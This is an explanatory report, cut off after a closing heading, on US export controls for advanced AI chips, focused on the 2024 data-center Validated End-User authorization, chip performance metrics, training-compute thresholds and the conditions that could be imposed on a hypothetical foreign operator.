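# Data-center validated end-user authorizations as conditional access to US AI chips

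## US chip export controls and two ways to regulate computing

The Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorization lets a named data center abroad receive advanced AI chips without a separate US export licence for each shipment. In exchange, the operator accepts conditions on security, customers, inspection, and where the chips and their computing power go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with civil and military uses, created the authorization on 2 October 2024. On 15 January 2025, BIS rewrote it as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that added a limit on large training runs. BIS never enforced that scheme, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it. The 2026 rule also put a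 new control on data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Conditions like these govern how a chip's owner uses it for years after the sale. A government can use them to exclude particular customers. It is unresolved whether they could also regulate the computing itself, for instance by applying the same limit on the size of training runs to American, French and Chinese customers.

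### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Only a relatively small percentage of US exports need one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Congress gave the President the power to regulate exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Government Accountability Office describes the Commerce Department as the main body that carries out the Act. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover first shipments from the United States, later shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports) and handovers inside a foreign country (in-country transfers). A data center in Riyadh may therefore need US permission to sell its used servers to a neighbour, even years after buying them.

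Exporters can ship some controlled goods without applying for an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes licence exceptions, which any exporter may use for shipments that meet their terms. BIS can also vet a company in advance and grant it validated end-user (VEU) status, which allows suppliers to ship listed items to it.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

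The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October of that year. BIS restated its reasons when it revised the rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Developers use these chips to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS wrote that China wanted the chips to build and run such models as part of an effort to overtake the American and allied armed forces.

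In the preamble to its data-center rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS raises a second worry, that advanced models could spread dangerous capabilities by "lowering the barrier to develop cyberweapons" or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the military argument, which concerns particular states, this one concerns the models themselves. A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is no safer because a company from a friendly country trained it. BIS could reply that the developer's home still matters because friendly governments can supervise their own developers. The controls have followed the military argument. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes the trend since October 2022 as an effort, with fits and starts, to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for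 frontier AI.

(Readers who turn to the 2026 documents will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones have "AI". BIS changed the wording to comply with an executive order. The term does not mark out a new class of chip.)

### Item, destination, user and use

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

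The first consideration is the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List with a numbered entry for each kind of controlled good. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which sets limits based on speed.

BIS sorts destination countries into overlapping groups, three of which matter for chips. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS usually names Macau separately. The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. In October 2023, BIS extended them to all three groups, except for countries that also appear in A:5 or A:6, two groups of close partners. The extension brought in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and created the demand that the Data Center VEU was meant to meet. BIS opened the authorization to data centers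 in places where chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended the licence requirement worldwide on paper. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule returned to the three groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, which occurs when controlled chips or their computing power pass to a user or use that BIS has not authorized.

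An exporter may need a licence because of who the user is, even if the destination alone would not require one. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS repeated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this applies wherever the company is located, so an exporter needs a licence to send such chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Dublin. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarizes the guidance. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organizations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

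The last factor is how the goods will be used. Goods that otherwise need no licence can require one if they are for work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. These controls are harder to apply, because an exporter can read a chip's speed off a datasheet but has to find out or infer what a customer intends. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also separates controls based on the item from controls based on its use. An exporter who ships a listed item without the necessary licence breaks the law regardless of what he knew. Many use-based controls apply only to an exporter with "knowledge", which BIS defines to include reason to know and awareness of a high probability. In July 2025 BIS reached a $140 million settlement with an exporter based on that wider definition, the first of its kind.

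Exporters can still ship chips that require a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one, and their chances depend on its review policy. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed that it would deny applications for Country Group D:5 and Macau. It presumed that it would approve applications for the other listed countries, unless the recipient or its parent was headquartered in D:5 or Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) softened the policy in January 2026, and BIS now reviews applications for certain chips bound for China case by case.

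All four facts concern an item that moves, which left a gap, because a company that rents computing power over the internet receives no chip. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a licence. BIS could work around this gap by attaching conditions to an authorization. It did not regulate rentals, but it controlled the chips, so it could require an operator to make promises about rentals as a condition of getting them.

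### Counting chips and counting operations

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The full definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the whole of entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

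The H100 is a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia lists the faster version at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data (NVIDIA, 2024). BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at about 989 trillion operations per second. The chip's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

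The H100 gets the same score with 8-bit numbers. It processes them twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. The formula includes the bit length because chips tend to double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so a limit on speed alone would depend on the number format used in the test. When the formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest.

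A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. They fall into the same class if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is consistent with the 1,600 figure.

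TPP describes what a chip can do in a second. Adding up the TPP of every chip in a building gives the building's capacity, and the sum stays the same whether the chips are training a model, answering questions from the public or standing idle. Training compute is a different quantity: the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. TPP is like an engine's power, and training compute like the distance on the odometer. The two connect through time:

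training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Lawmakers have used totals of 10^25 and 10^26 operations as thresholds. For a developer training with 16-bit numbers on H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, the time to reach either total depends on the size of the cluster.

| H100 chips | Combined TPP | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
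|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 3 days | 29 days |

A count of chips thus sets an upper limit on how much training an owner can do in a given period, but it doesn't show whether the owner trained anything. Ten thousand H100s could be used to train one model with 10^26 operations in ten months, or to run small jobs for hundreds of customers over the same period. The conversion between TPP and training operations also isn't fixed. If the developer switches to 8-bit numbers and still reaches 40 percent of peak, every training time in the table falls by half, but TPP stays the same because, unlike a plain count of operations, it is adjusted for bit length.

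A developer can also estimate training compute without looking at the hardware. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. By this rule, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. The developer knows these figures from the start, but the company that owns the chips may not.

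### Rules about actors and rules about activities

An actor-based rule depends on who a person is. For example, a bartender who can't serve anyone under 21 needs to see customers' identity cards. An activity-based rule, such as a speed limit, depends on what a person does. A police officer has to measure the car's speed but doesn't need to know who is driving.

The chip controls include both actor-based and activity-based rules. The licence requirement for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries is actor-based, and an exporter complies by tracing who owns the customer. A duty that begins when a training run passes a set number of operations is activity-based, and complying with it requires counting the operations. Many rules combine the two. For example, the data-center control of November 2026 applies according to where the customer has its headquarters, but exempts commercial recommender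 systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people next.

Because of such mixtures, a rule with a compute threshold is not necessarily neutral between countries. A nationality-neutral training rule is an activity-based rule on training runs that applies identically whatever the developer's nationality or headquarters. A drafter can test for this by changing only the developer's nationality, its headquarters or its parent's headquarters, while keeping the training run and everything else the same. If the legal result changes, the rule is not neutral. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations fails this test if it covers only companies headquartered in China, but passes if it covers all developers. A requirement to report all such runs also passes. A rule that exempts small firms can also pass, provided it exempts small Chinese and American firms alike.

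Two laws already use triggers of this kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to disclose safety information and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids large training runs or bases its duties on the developer's nationality.

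Both place their duties on the developer. A condition in an export authorization would instead bind the operator of a data center, and only an operator abroad that wants American chips. The condition could apply equally to every customer of a data center in Abu Dhabi, but a developer in Texas could still carry out the same run at home, because chips shipped within the United States need no export licence.

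## How a foreign data center could win approval under the 2024 rule

In October 2024, a data center operator in a country such as the United Arab Emirates had two main ways to obtain advanced American chips. Its suppliers could apply to BIS for licences as orders came in, or BIS could approve the operator itself as a Data Center VEU. Saffron Cloud, a hypothetical company, runs one data center in Abu Dhabi and another in Dubai and rents computing power to businesses. It wants 10,000 H100s and decides to seek VEU status. It has to follow section 748.15 of the EAR, in the version BIS published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2024.

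### Which data centers and which goods

Saffron could apply because exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the Emirates, which are outside D:5. A data center in London had little use for the authorization, because most buyers there could receive the chips without a licence. Exporters did need a licence to ship to Shanghai, but a data center there could not apply because China is in D:5. BIS did not name Macau when it excluded D:5, so on the wording alone a data center in Macau could have applied.

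Saffron can ask for authorization to receive chips and anything else on the Commerce Control List that needs a licence for the Emirates and is necessary for a data center, including software and technical information. BIS excluded the "600 series" of military goods and anything it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

### The application

Saffron sends BIS a written request, or a chip seller can file one on its behalf. The US government can also nominate a company, which is free to decline.

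Like every VEU applicant, Saffron gives BIS its street addresses, names its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and describes any dealings with governments or armed forces. It lists each item it wants, with the item's control-list number, performance and intended use. Someone with authority to bind the company then signs a statement on its letterhead, agreeing to the limits on use, to record-keeping and to on-site reviews by US officials.

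BIS added a second, much more intrusive set of questions for data centers. Saffron has to justify its need for each controlled item and disclose any business with organizations on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. It must describe its guards, monitoring, network and service providers, and its rules for which employees may enter the building or log in. It must also submit plans for cybersecurity and handling incidents, and explain how it checks the identity of the customers who rent its machines.

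Two of the questions concern what the chips will be used for. Saffron must list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it or the circumstances are similarly exceptional. It must also supply a "technology control plan" that describes how much computing power its various end uses require. BIS therefore learns about the planned computing before it approves anything, but much of what a company like Saffron can report is a forecast, because some customers haven't signed yet and those who have may change what they run.

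On suppliers, BIS asked applicants for a plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. This wording, in the supplement that applicants have to follow, is stricter than the rule's preamble, where BIS wrote that they should have a plan to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors. A power supply from a Chinese factory that is not on any US blacklist would be acceptable under the preamble's wording but not the supplement's. Taken literally, the supplement's wording would be hard for almost any data center to meet.

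BIS treats everything in the request as a continuing statement of fact. If Saffron sells a stake to a new shareholder, for instance, and the change is material to the authorization, Saffron has to tell BIS promptly, even while the application is pending.

### Review by four departments

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve Saffron. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, other agencies. The committee considers Saffron's record of complying with US export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent the misuse or diversion of computing resources. It may want to visit the site before deciding. It also considers factors outside Saffron's control, such as the Emirates' own export controls and their support for the international groups that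 coordinate such controls.

The committee follows rules that BIS wrote in 2007 for the older General VEU, set out in *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. Approval takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it, but a majority can remove a company later. A department that disagrees with a decision can take it to a higher interagency committee. The members have 30 calendar days to decide after they have all received a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. With so much to submit, Saffron could easily wait longer than a month.

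Saffron may also need its government's help. In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a press release issued two days before the rule took effect, lists host-government assurances only among the things that the program "may include". Section 748.15 itself does not mention them. The omission probably made little practical difference, since the State Department could withhold its vote until it was satisfied. A company with excellent security could therefore fail because of a diplomatic disagreement in which it had no part.

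A refusal does not worsen Saffron's legal position, because it triggers no new licence requirement and suppliers can still apply for ordinary licences to ship to the company.

### From the approval letter to the first delivery

If the committee agrees, BIS sends Saffron a letter listing the items it may receive and the conditions it must meet. These conditions may cover security, inspections, access and how much computing power particular customers may use. BIS tailors them to the risks it sees in each case, so two operators in the same city could receive different terms. To bind every approved data center to one training limit, BIS would have to write that limit into each letter or change the regulation.

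BIS then adds Saffron to the list of validated end users, Supplement No. 7 to part 748, and publishes the change in the Federal Register. The list has columns for the company, the eligible items and the approved addresses, but none for the conditions, so a competitor or researcher could learn from it which of Saffron's buildings were approved but not what Saffron had promised.

Saffron can start receiving goods once it is on the list. Before the first shipment, the seller must have Saffron certify how it will use the goods and that it will comply with the VEU requirements. The two companies also agree in writing on when the seller will send notice of its shipments. In each notice, the seller lists the contents with their control-list numbers and states that they are being shipped under the authorization.

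According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the seller needs no licence if the items, recipient's name and delivery address match Saffron's entry on the list. A delivery to a warehouse Saffron has just rented in Sharjah would not match. If a manufacturer in Taiwan assembles the servers and ships them from there, the shipment counts as a reexport, and the manufacturer must include it in one of its two yearly reports to BIS.

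### What the status does not allow

Saffron may use the chips only in its own facilities at approved locations. It can move servers from Abu Dhabi to Dubai if BIS has approved both sites, but it cannot sell or lend them to another company in the Emirates, even one that BIS has approved. It needs separate permission to send them to Oman, because each authorization applies to a single country and does not by itself allow reexports.

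Holders of General VEU status may use their goods in their own facilities or in others that they can show they effectively control, but BIS did not give data centers the second option. Many data-center operators rent their space, and BIS did not explain in section 748.15 whether a leased hall counts as an operator's "own facility".

None of these limits stops Saffron from renting out computing power, which BIS then treated as outside the EAR. The authorization does bar using the goods for activities BIS restricts elsewhere in its rules, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Any further control over Saffron's customers must come from the conditions in its letter.

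BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part. The paragraph that reserves this power sets no grounds or notice period and contains no instructions for chips already installed, so the clearest effect of revocation is to stop further deliveries. Revocation is therefore a stronger threat to an operator that is still expanding than to one that has all the chips it needs. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS removed three companies from the wider program on 2 December 2024, in a rule aimed at advanced chip production.

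### When the conditions lapse

Saffron's obligations may end without any decision about Saffron. Under paragraph (h) of section 748.15, conditions on particular items stop binding an operator once those items no longer need a licence for its location, or once they qualify for a licence exception, whose terms the operator must then follow. If BIS let exporters ship H100s to the Emirates without a licence, Saffron would no longer have to meet the conditions on the H100s it already owned, including any limit on what its customers could run on them. It would still be liable for earlier violations, BIS could still review the records of the old shipments, and the general rules of the EAR would still apply to the chips.

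The clause is older than the data-center program. In April 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed spelling out the principle for the General VEU, whose holders were mostly chip factories and their suppliers. The clause makes sense for factory equipment because, without it, a vetted company would still have duties that another company would not have if it bought the same machine after the controls ended.

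However, the clause would cause a problem for a limit on training. BIS might lift controls on a chip because faster ones have appeared, or on a country because relations have improved. The limit would then end along with the licence requirement, even though a large training run on those chips would be no less dangerous. A training limit meant to last would need a legal basis other than the control on the chip.

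### How the bargain compares with ordinary licensing

Approval saves Saffron time and gives it more certainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2012 that validated end users can obtain listed items without waiting for their suppliers to get licences, and the same was true of data centers under the 2024 rule. Saffron can also buy from any seller, since the approval belongs to the buyer. The approval probably doesn't give Saffron access to chips it couldn't otherwise have bought, since BIS already leaned towards approving licences for most buyers in the Emirates. In return, Saffron shows the US government its customer list and security plans, admits US inspectors and reports twice a year. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often Saffron buys. An operator that adds servers every few months would avoid repeated waits, but one that needs a single large delivery might do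 better with a single licence.

The chip seller has the easiest part. It doesn't have to apply for a licence for each sale, and it can promise a delivery date with more confidence. In return, it collects the certification, sends the notices, keeps the records and checks every shipment against the list. A shipment outside the terms of the authorization needs its own licence, so the seller has good reason to check carefully.

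The US government gives up the chance to refuse each shipment. It may also give up some control over quantity, because the official list has no column for the number of chips and a cap would have to come from the conditions in the operator's letter. In return, it gets a direct promise from the company that will hold the chips for years, and it can inspect the company and threaten to cut off its supplies. BIS can also attach conditions to an ordinary licence, but it usually deals with the seller, who may have no further contact with the machines after delivery. The VEU review also lets the four departments examine a whole operation once and in depth, whereas a licence application shows them one transaction at a time.

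### Ten expected applications

BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, so it was evidently planning for a handful of large operators. The figure comes from the paperwork estimate that US agencies publish with new regulations. BIS did not explain how it reached the figure or what period it covered. In the same passage, BIS estimated that its whole application system took 29.4 minutes per submission and 33,133 hours in total, which works out to about 67,600 submissions. Half an hour seems too short for a request that includes a cybersecurity plan and a list of potential customers.

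It remains unconfirmed whether any data center ever won approval. The list that BIS published with the rule on 2 October 2024 names eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all with General status. That list was very unlikely to include a data center, because BIS had only just begun to accept applications. BIS has to add a data center to the list before the center can receive anything, so later versions of the list would show any approval after that date.

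Applicants had only fifteen weeks to win approval on these terms before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced them with the terms in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

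## What the 2024 conditions governed: sites, chips, customers and computations

If BIS had approved Saffron Cloud in late 2024, the company's duties would have come from three sources. Section 748.15 imposed some duties on every approved data center. Others would have come from Saffron's own application, because BIS treated the answers in it as continuing statements of fact. The approval letter would have set the rest.

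The rule's preamble in the Federal Register, where BIS gave five examples of conditions, is the best guide to what a letter might have contained. An operator might have held a letter without appearing on the public list of validated end users. Nixon Peabody describes a case in the older VEU program in which BIS confirmed that an approval letter was valid although BIS had not yet updated the list.

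### Sites and chips

One example was a commitment to meet physical and logical security requirements. Logical security means controlling who can log in and what they can then reach. BIS did not fix the requirements in advance, but it gave round-the-clock monitoring and monitoring by an outside firm as examples. In the preamble it also mentioned the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, but it left NIST out of the supplement that applicants have to follow. Saffron therefore proposes its own level of protection, and the reviewing departments decide whether it is enough.

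Saffron also submits a plan for logging and monitoring. BIS did not say what the logs should record. A record of logins would help catch an intruder, while a record of how many chips each customer used, and for how long, would also help reveal a large training run.

These security duties don't depend on who rents the machines or what they run. Saffron needs the same guards and firewalls if a Dutch start-up replaces an Emirati bank as its tenant, or if the bank switches from detecting fraud to training a language model. Another of the five examples, a commitment to let US officials inspect the site, also applies whatever the tenant or use. Inspectors may examine the records behind Saffron's reports to BIS, so they can check how customers use the chips as well as the site's physical security.

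Besides keeping the chips at approved sites, Saffron mainly has to account for them. Twice a year it reports its inventory, when the goods arrived and who received them. The report for the first half of the year is due on 15 July and the one for the second half on 15 January. Suppliers that ship to Saffron from a third country file their own reports on the same dates, with quantities and values, so BIS can compare the two. If a server maker in Taiwan reports delivering 10,000 H100s and Saffron lists 9,400, BIS has a good reason to visit. Sellers that ship directly from the United States do not have to file this report, so BIS would need another source to check Saffron's count of their deliveries.

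The earliest any operator could have owed a report was 15 January 2025, the day BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The reporting system probably never operated in its original form.

The requirement to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data center also concerns hardware, but unlike an inventory, it is an actor-based rule about suppliers. Saffron may have to reject one of two technically identical power supplies because of where it came from.

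### Customers

BIS learns the names of Saffron's customers from the application and from every six-monthly report. It also asks about dealings with blacklisted organizations. In the supplement, this question covers only BIS's own lists, but the preamble adds several sanctions lists kept by the Treasury and State Departments.

Two of the five sample conditions would bar some people from access entirely. Saffron might have to refuse access to individuals working for "entities and/or countries of concern", and to "any national" working for or on behalf of a party on the Entity List. BIS did not define an entity or a country of concern. The terms most likely cover the D:5 countries, Macau and companies headquartered there, because BIS uses those categories in its other chip rules, but a letter could have defined them differently.

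On this wording, a person's employer seems to matter more than their nationality. Saffron would have to refuse access to a French engineer employed by a listed Chinese company. It could probably admit a Chinese citizen employed by a hospital in Abu Dhabi, since she works neither for a listed company nor for a foreign government. Both conditions are still actor-based, because Saffron has to find out who wants access and on whose behalf, whatever task they have in mind.

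The remaining example, a commitment to "not provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern", is harder to classify. It limits the quantity of computation, but Saffron has to measure that quantity only for customers of concern. Every other customer can use as much as Saffron will sell. If BIS had left out "to entities or countries of concern", the limit would also have applied to Dutch, Emirati and American customers.

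It is also unclear how the threshold would fit with the two access bans. If Saffron has to turn away everyone who works for an entity of concern, that entity can't use any computing power, so a cap would have no effect. BIS joined its examples with "and/or", so it may have intended a ban for the most worrying customers and a cap for others.

BIS gave neither a number nor a unit for the threshold. "Computing power" could mean capacity, such as the combined TPP of the chips a customer uses at one time, or it could mean a total number of operations. Under a capacity cap of 1,000 H100s, a customer could still complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 292 days, on the assumptions used earlier. A cap on total operations would stop the run at the limit, however long it took to get there. In November 2026, BIS published a threshold for a similar control and defined it by capacity. According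 to Morrison Foerster, that threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and it again counts only computing power for customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

### Computations

BIS also set no unit for the forecasts in the technology control plan, which estimate the computing power Saffron needs for each end use. The wording allows Saffron to write that weather forecasting needs 500 chips and language models need 6,000, or to give percentages of its capacity. The committee could make these figures a condition, but otherwise they don't cap anything.

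The forecast may still matter after approval, because Saffron must promptly report any material change in what it told BIS. If Saffron forecasts that its largest job will use 2,000 chips and a customer then books 9,000, Saffron would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial, whatever the customer's nationality. But an operator that had forecast enormous training runs from the start would have nothing new to report when they took place.

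Every six months, Saffron also reports how its computing power is used and what each customer does with its share. BIS asked for this information "as appropriate", so an entry as short as "language model training, 6,000 chips" might be enough. BIS did not ask for the total operations in a training run, the size of the model or the results of any safety tests.

A report could still have consequences, since BIS can revise or revoke an authorization. If officials objected to what they read about a customer's training run, they could change Saffron's terms whatever the customer's nationality. But Saffron could not know in advance which computations they would object to.

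Only one provision in section 748.15 directly prohibits computations. It bars Saffron from using the chips for any activities described in part 744 of the EAR, where BIS collects its controls on end uses and end users. Those controls normally bind an exporter that knows, when it ships the goods, that they will go to a restricted use. For approved data centers, BIS applied the same list to how the chips are used after they arrive.

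It did not repeat the knowledge requirement when it did so. On a literal reading, a customer who hid a weapons project from Saffron would have used the chips for a prohibited activity, and Saffron would have unknowingly broken its terms. Saffron could reply that the activities "described" in part 744 are the ones an exporter knows about, but the rule doesn't settle which reading is correct.

BIS did not limit data centers to civilian work, so Saffron could rent computing power to the Emirati armed forces, provided that the work fell outside part 744 and the letter did not forbid it. Under General VEU status, Chinese holders may use their goods only for civil purposes, while Indian holders may also use them for military ones.

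### Which part 744 bans apply to everyone

Some restrictions in Part 744 cover every user in the world, and others cover a handful of countries. The table sorts the main ones as they stood in the March edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024).

| What BIS restricts | Where the restriction applies |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide |
| Whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons | Everywhere except members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on such goods |
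| Nuclear explosives and some nuclear fuel work | Everywhere except a list of exempt countries |
| Missiles and drones that deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Worldwide, except for the government nuclear delivery programs of the United States, Britain and France |
| Other rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres | Country Group D:4 |
| Military and military-intelligence uses | Named countries, including China and Russia |
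| Supercomputers | Country Group D:5 and Macau |
| Supplies to organizations on the Entity List | The listed organizations |

Only the ban on chemical and biological weapons is the same for everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* covers their design, production, stockpiling and repair "in or by any country or destination, worldwide". No licence exception applies. BIS considers the importing country's record on weapons proliferation when it reviews a licence application, but it denies any export that would make a material contribution to such a weapon.

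In some places, the nuclear and missile bans apply almost regardless of who the customer is. The nuclear exemption depends on the destination of the goods, so in a data center outside the exempt countries, the ban covers every customer. The missile ban covers work "in or by" a D:4 country, so the data center's location might trigger it even for a European customer. The military restrictions depend much more on the customer. Planning fuel deliveries for the Russian army and for the Emirati army may take the same software and the same number of operations, but only the Russian job falls under part 744.

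The ban on chemical and biological weapons used to depend on the country too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it from certain countries to all destinations, so there is a precedent within export controls for making a country-based restriction on an activity universal. A training limit would be harder to extend this way, because a company may have good reasons to train a very large model, while hardly anyone defends making biological weapons.

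Part 744 also restricts American staff and contractors because of their own nationality. A US person may not perform any service that they know may assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. If Saffron hires an engineer from Texas, she must refuse such work even on equipment that contains no American parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) explains how part 744 could apply to AI training in three situations: shipping chips to a cloud provider, changing the use or user of chips that the provider already has, and providing services as a US person. In each, a licence may be necessary if the person knows that the resulting model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS described all three in terms of training for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5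 country such as China, although the worldwide ban on biological weapons still applied to everybody else.

### Changing the customer, then the computation

The neutrality test described earlier changes only the customer, which shows whether a rule depends on the actor. Changing only the computation shows whether the rule depends on the activity, and a rule can depend on both.

Suppose Saffron's letter bars organizations on the Entity List and limits any company with a Chinese parent to 10^25 operations per training run. Both conditions are invented, but they follow BIS's examples.

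| Job on Saffron's chips | Result | Same computation, different customer | Same customer, different computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dutch company trains a model with 10^26 operations and does no safety testing | Allowed | Chinese-owned company: barred | Work on a biological weapon: barred |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company does the same run | Barred | Dutch company: allowed | Run of 10^24 operations: allowed |
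| Any customer does a small job for a biological weapon | Barred | Still barred | Small job for a vaccine: allowed |
| A company on the Entity List does a small inference job (running a model that someone has already trained) | Barred | Unlisted company: allowed | Any other job: still barred |

The Dutch company's failure to test its model has no legal effect. BIS asked applicants about building security and their tenants' identities, but not about the safety of the models that tenants train. Saffron would have to name the company in its next report and describe the work. If the company rented all 10,000 of Saffron's H100s, the run would take about 292 days, so at least one report would be due before it ended.

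It would be a stretch to apply the ban on biological weapons to the Dutch run just because someone could later use the model to design such a weapon. The ban covers goods that a person knows will be used to design or make a weapon, and a general-purpose model has many other uses. BIS also worded its nuclear ban to include goods used "directly or indirectly", but left those words out of the chemical and biological one. In its 2025 statement, BIS does trace a path from chips to a model to a weapon. An indirect link can therefore be enough, but only where someone knows about the weapon, and the possibility that a stranger will misuse the model falls well short of such knowledge.

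Both changes alter the result for the Singapore subsidiary. The limit is a mixed rule because it applies only to a large run by a company with a Chinese parent, so Saffron has to trace the company's ownership and measure its computing. Without such a term in the letter, section 748.15 would not clearly have stopped the run, because the subsidiary would be renting the chips, not receiving them. If BIS had defined a country of concern by a customer's own address, the subsidiary could have gone ahead despite the limit.

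The biological weapons job shows that an activity-based rule doesn't need a threshold. The job is illegal because of its purpose, however little computing it takes and whoever the customer is. The ban therefore applies equally to customers of every nationality, but Saffron has to judge each job's purpose rather than count its operations, which is hard because two customers can run the same protein-design software for opposite purposes.

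The Entity List case is the purest example of an actor-based rule. BIS can list a company for its conduct, such as supplying terrorists or obstructing an inspection, but once the company is listed, Saffron has to refuse its translation jobs as well as its missile simulations. Under part 744, BIS cannot use its general power to list organizations against a US person, so an American developer that did the same things as a listed foreign company would stay off the list.

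These four cases make most of the 2024 obligations easy to classify. The access bans and the exclusion of Chinese suppliers are actor-based, and the cap on computing power for entities of concern is mixed. The chemical and biological weapons ban and parts of the nuclear and missile bans are activity-based and apply to all customers. The customer lists, the inventory, the technology control plan and the six-monthly reports only collect information, unless BIS acts on it. The site-security duties depend on neither the customer nor the computation. Of the five sample conditions, three depend on who the customer is, two apply whatever the customer does, and none applies to a computation regardless of who runs it.

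### How the conditions matched BIS's reasons

BIS's conditions suited its military reason for controlling AI chips much better than its worry that advanced models would spread dangerous capabilities.

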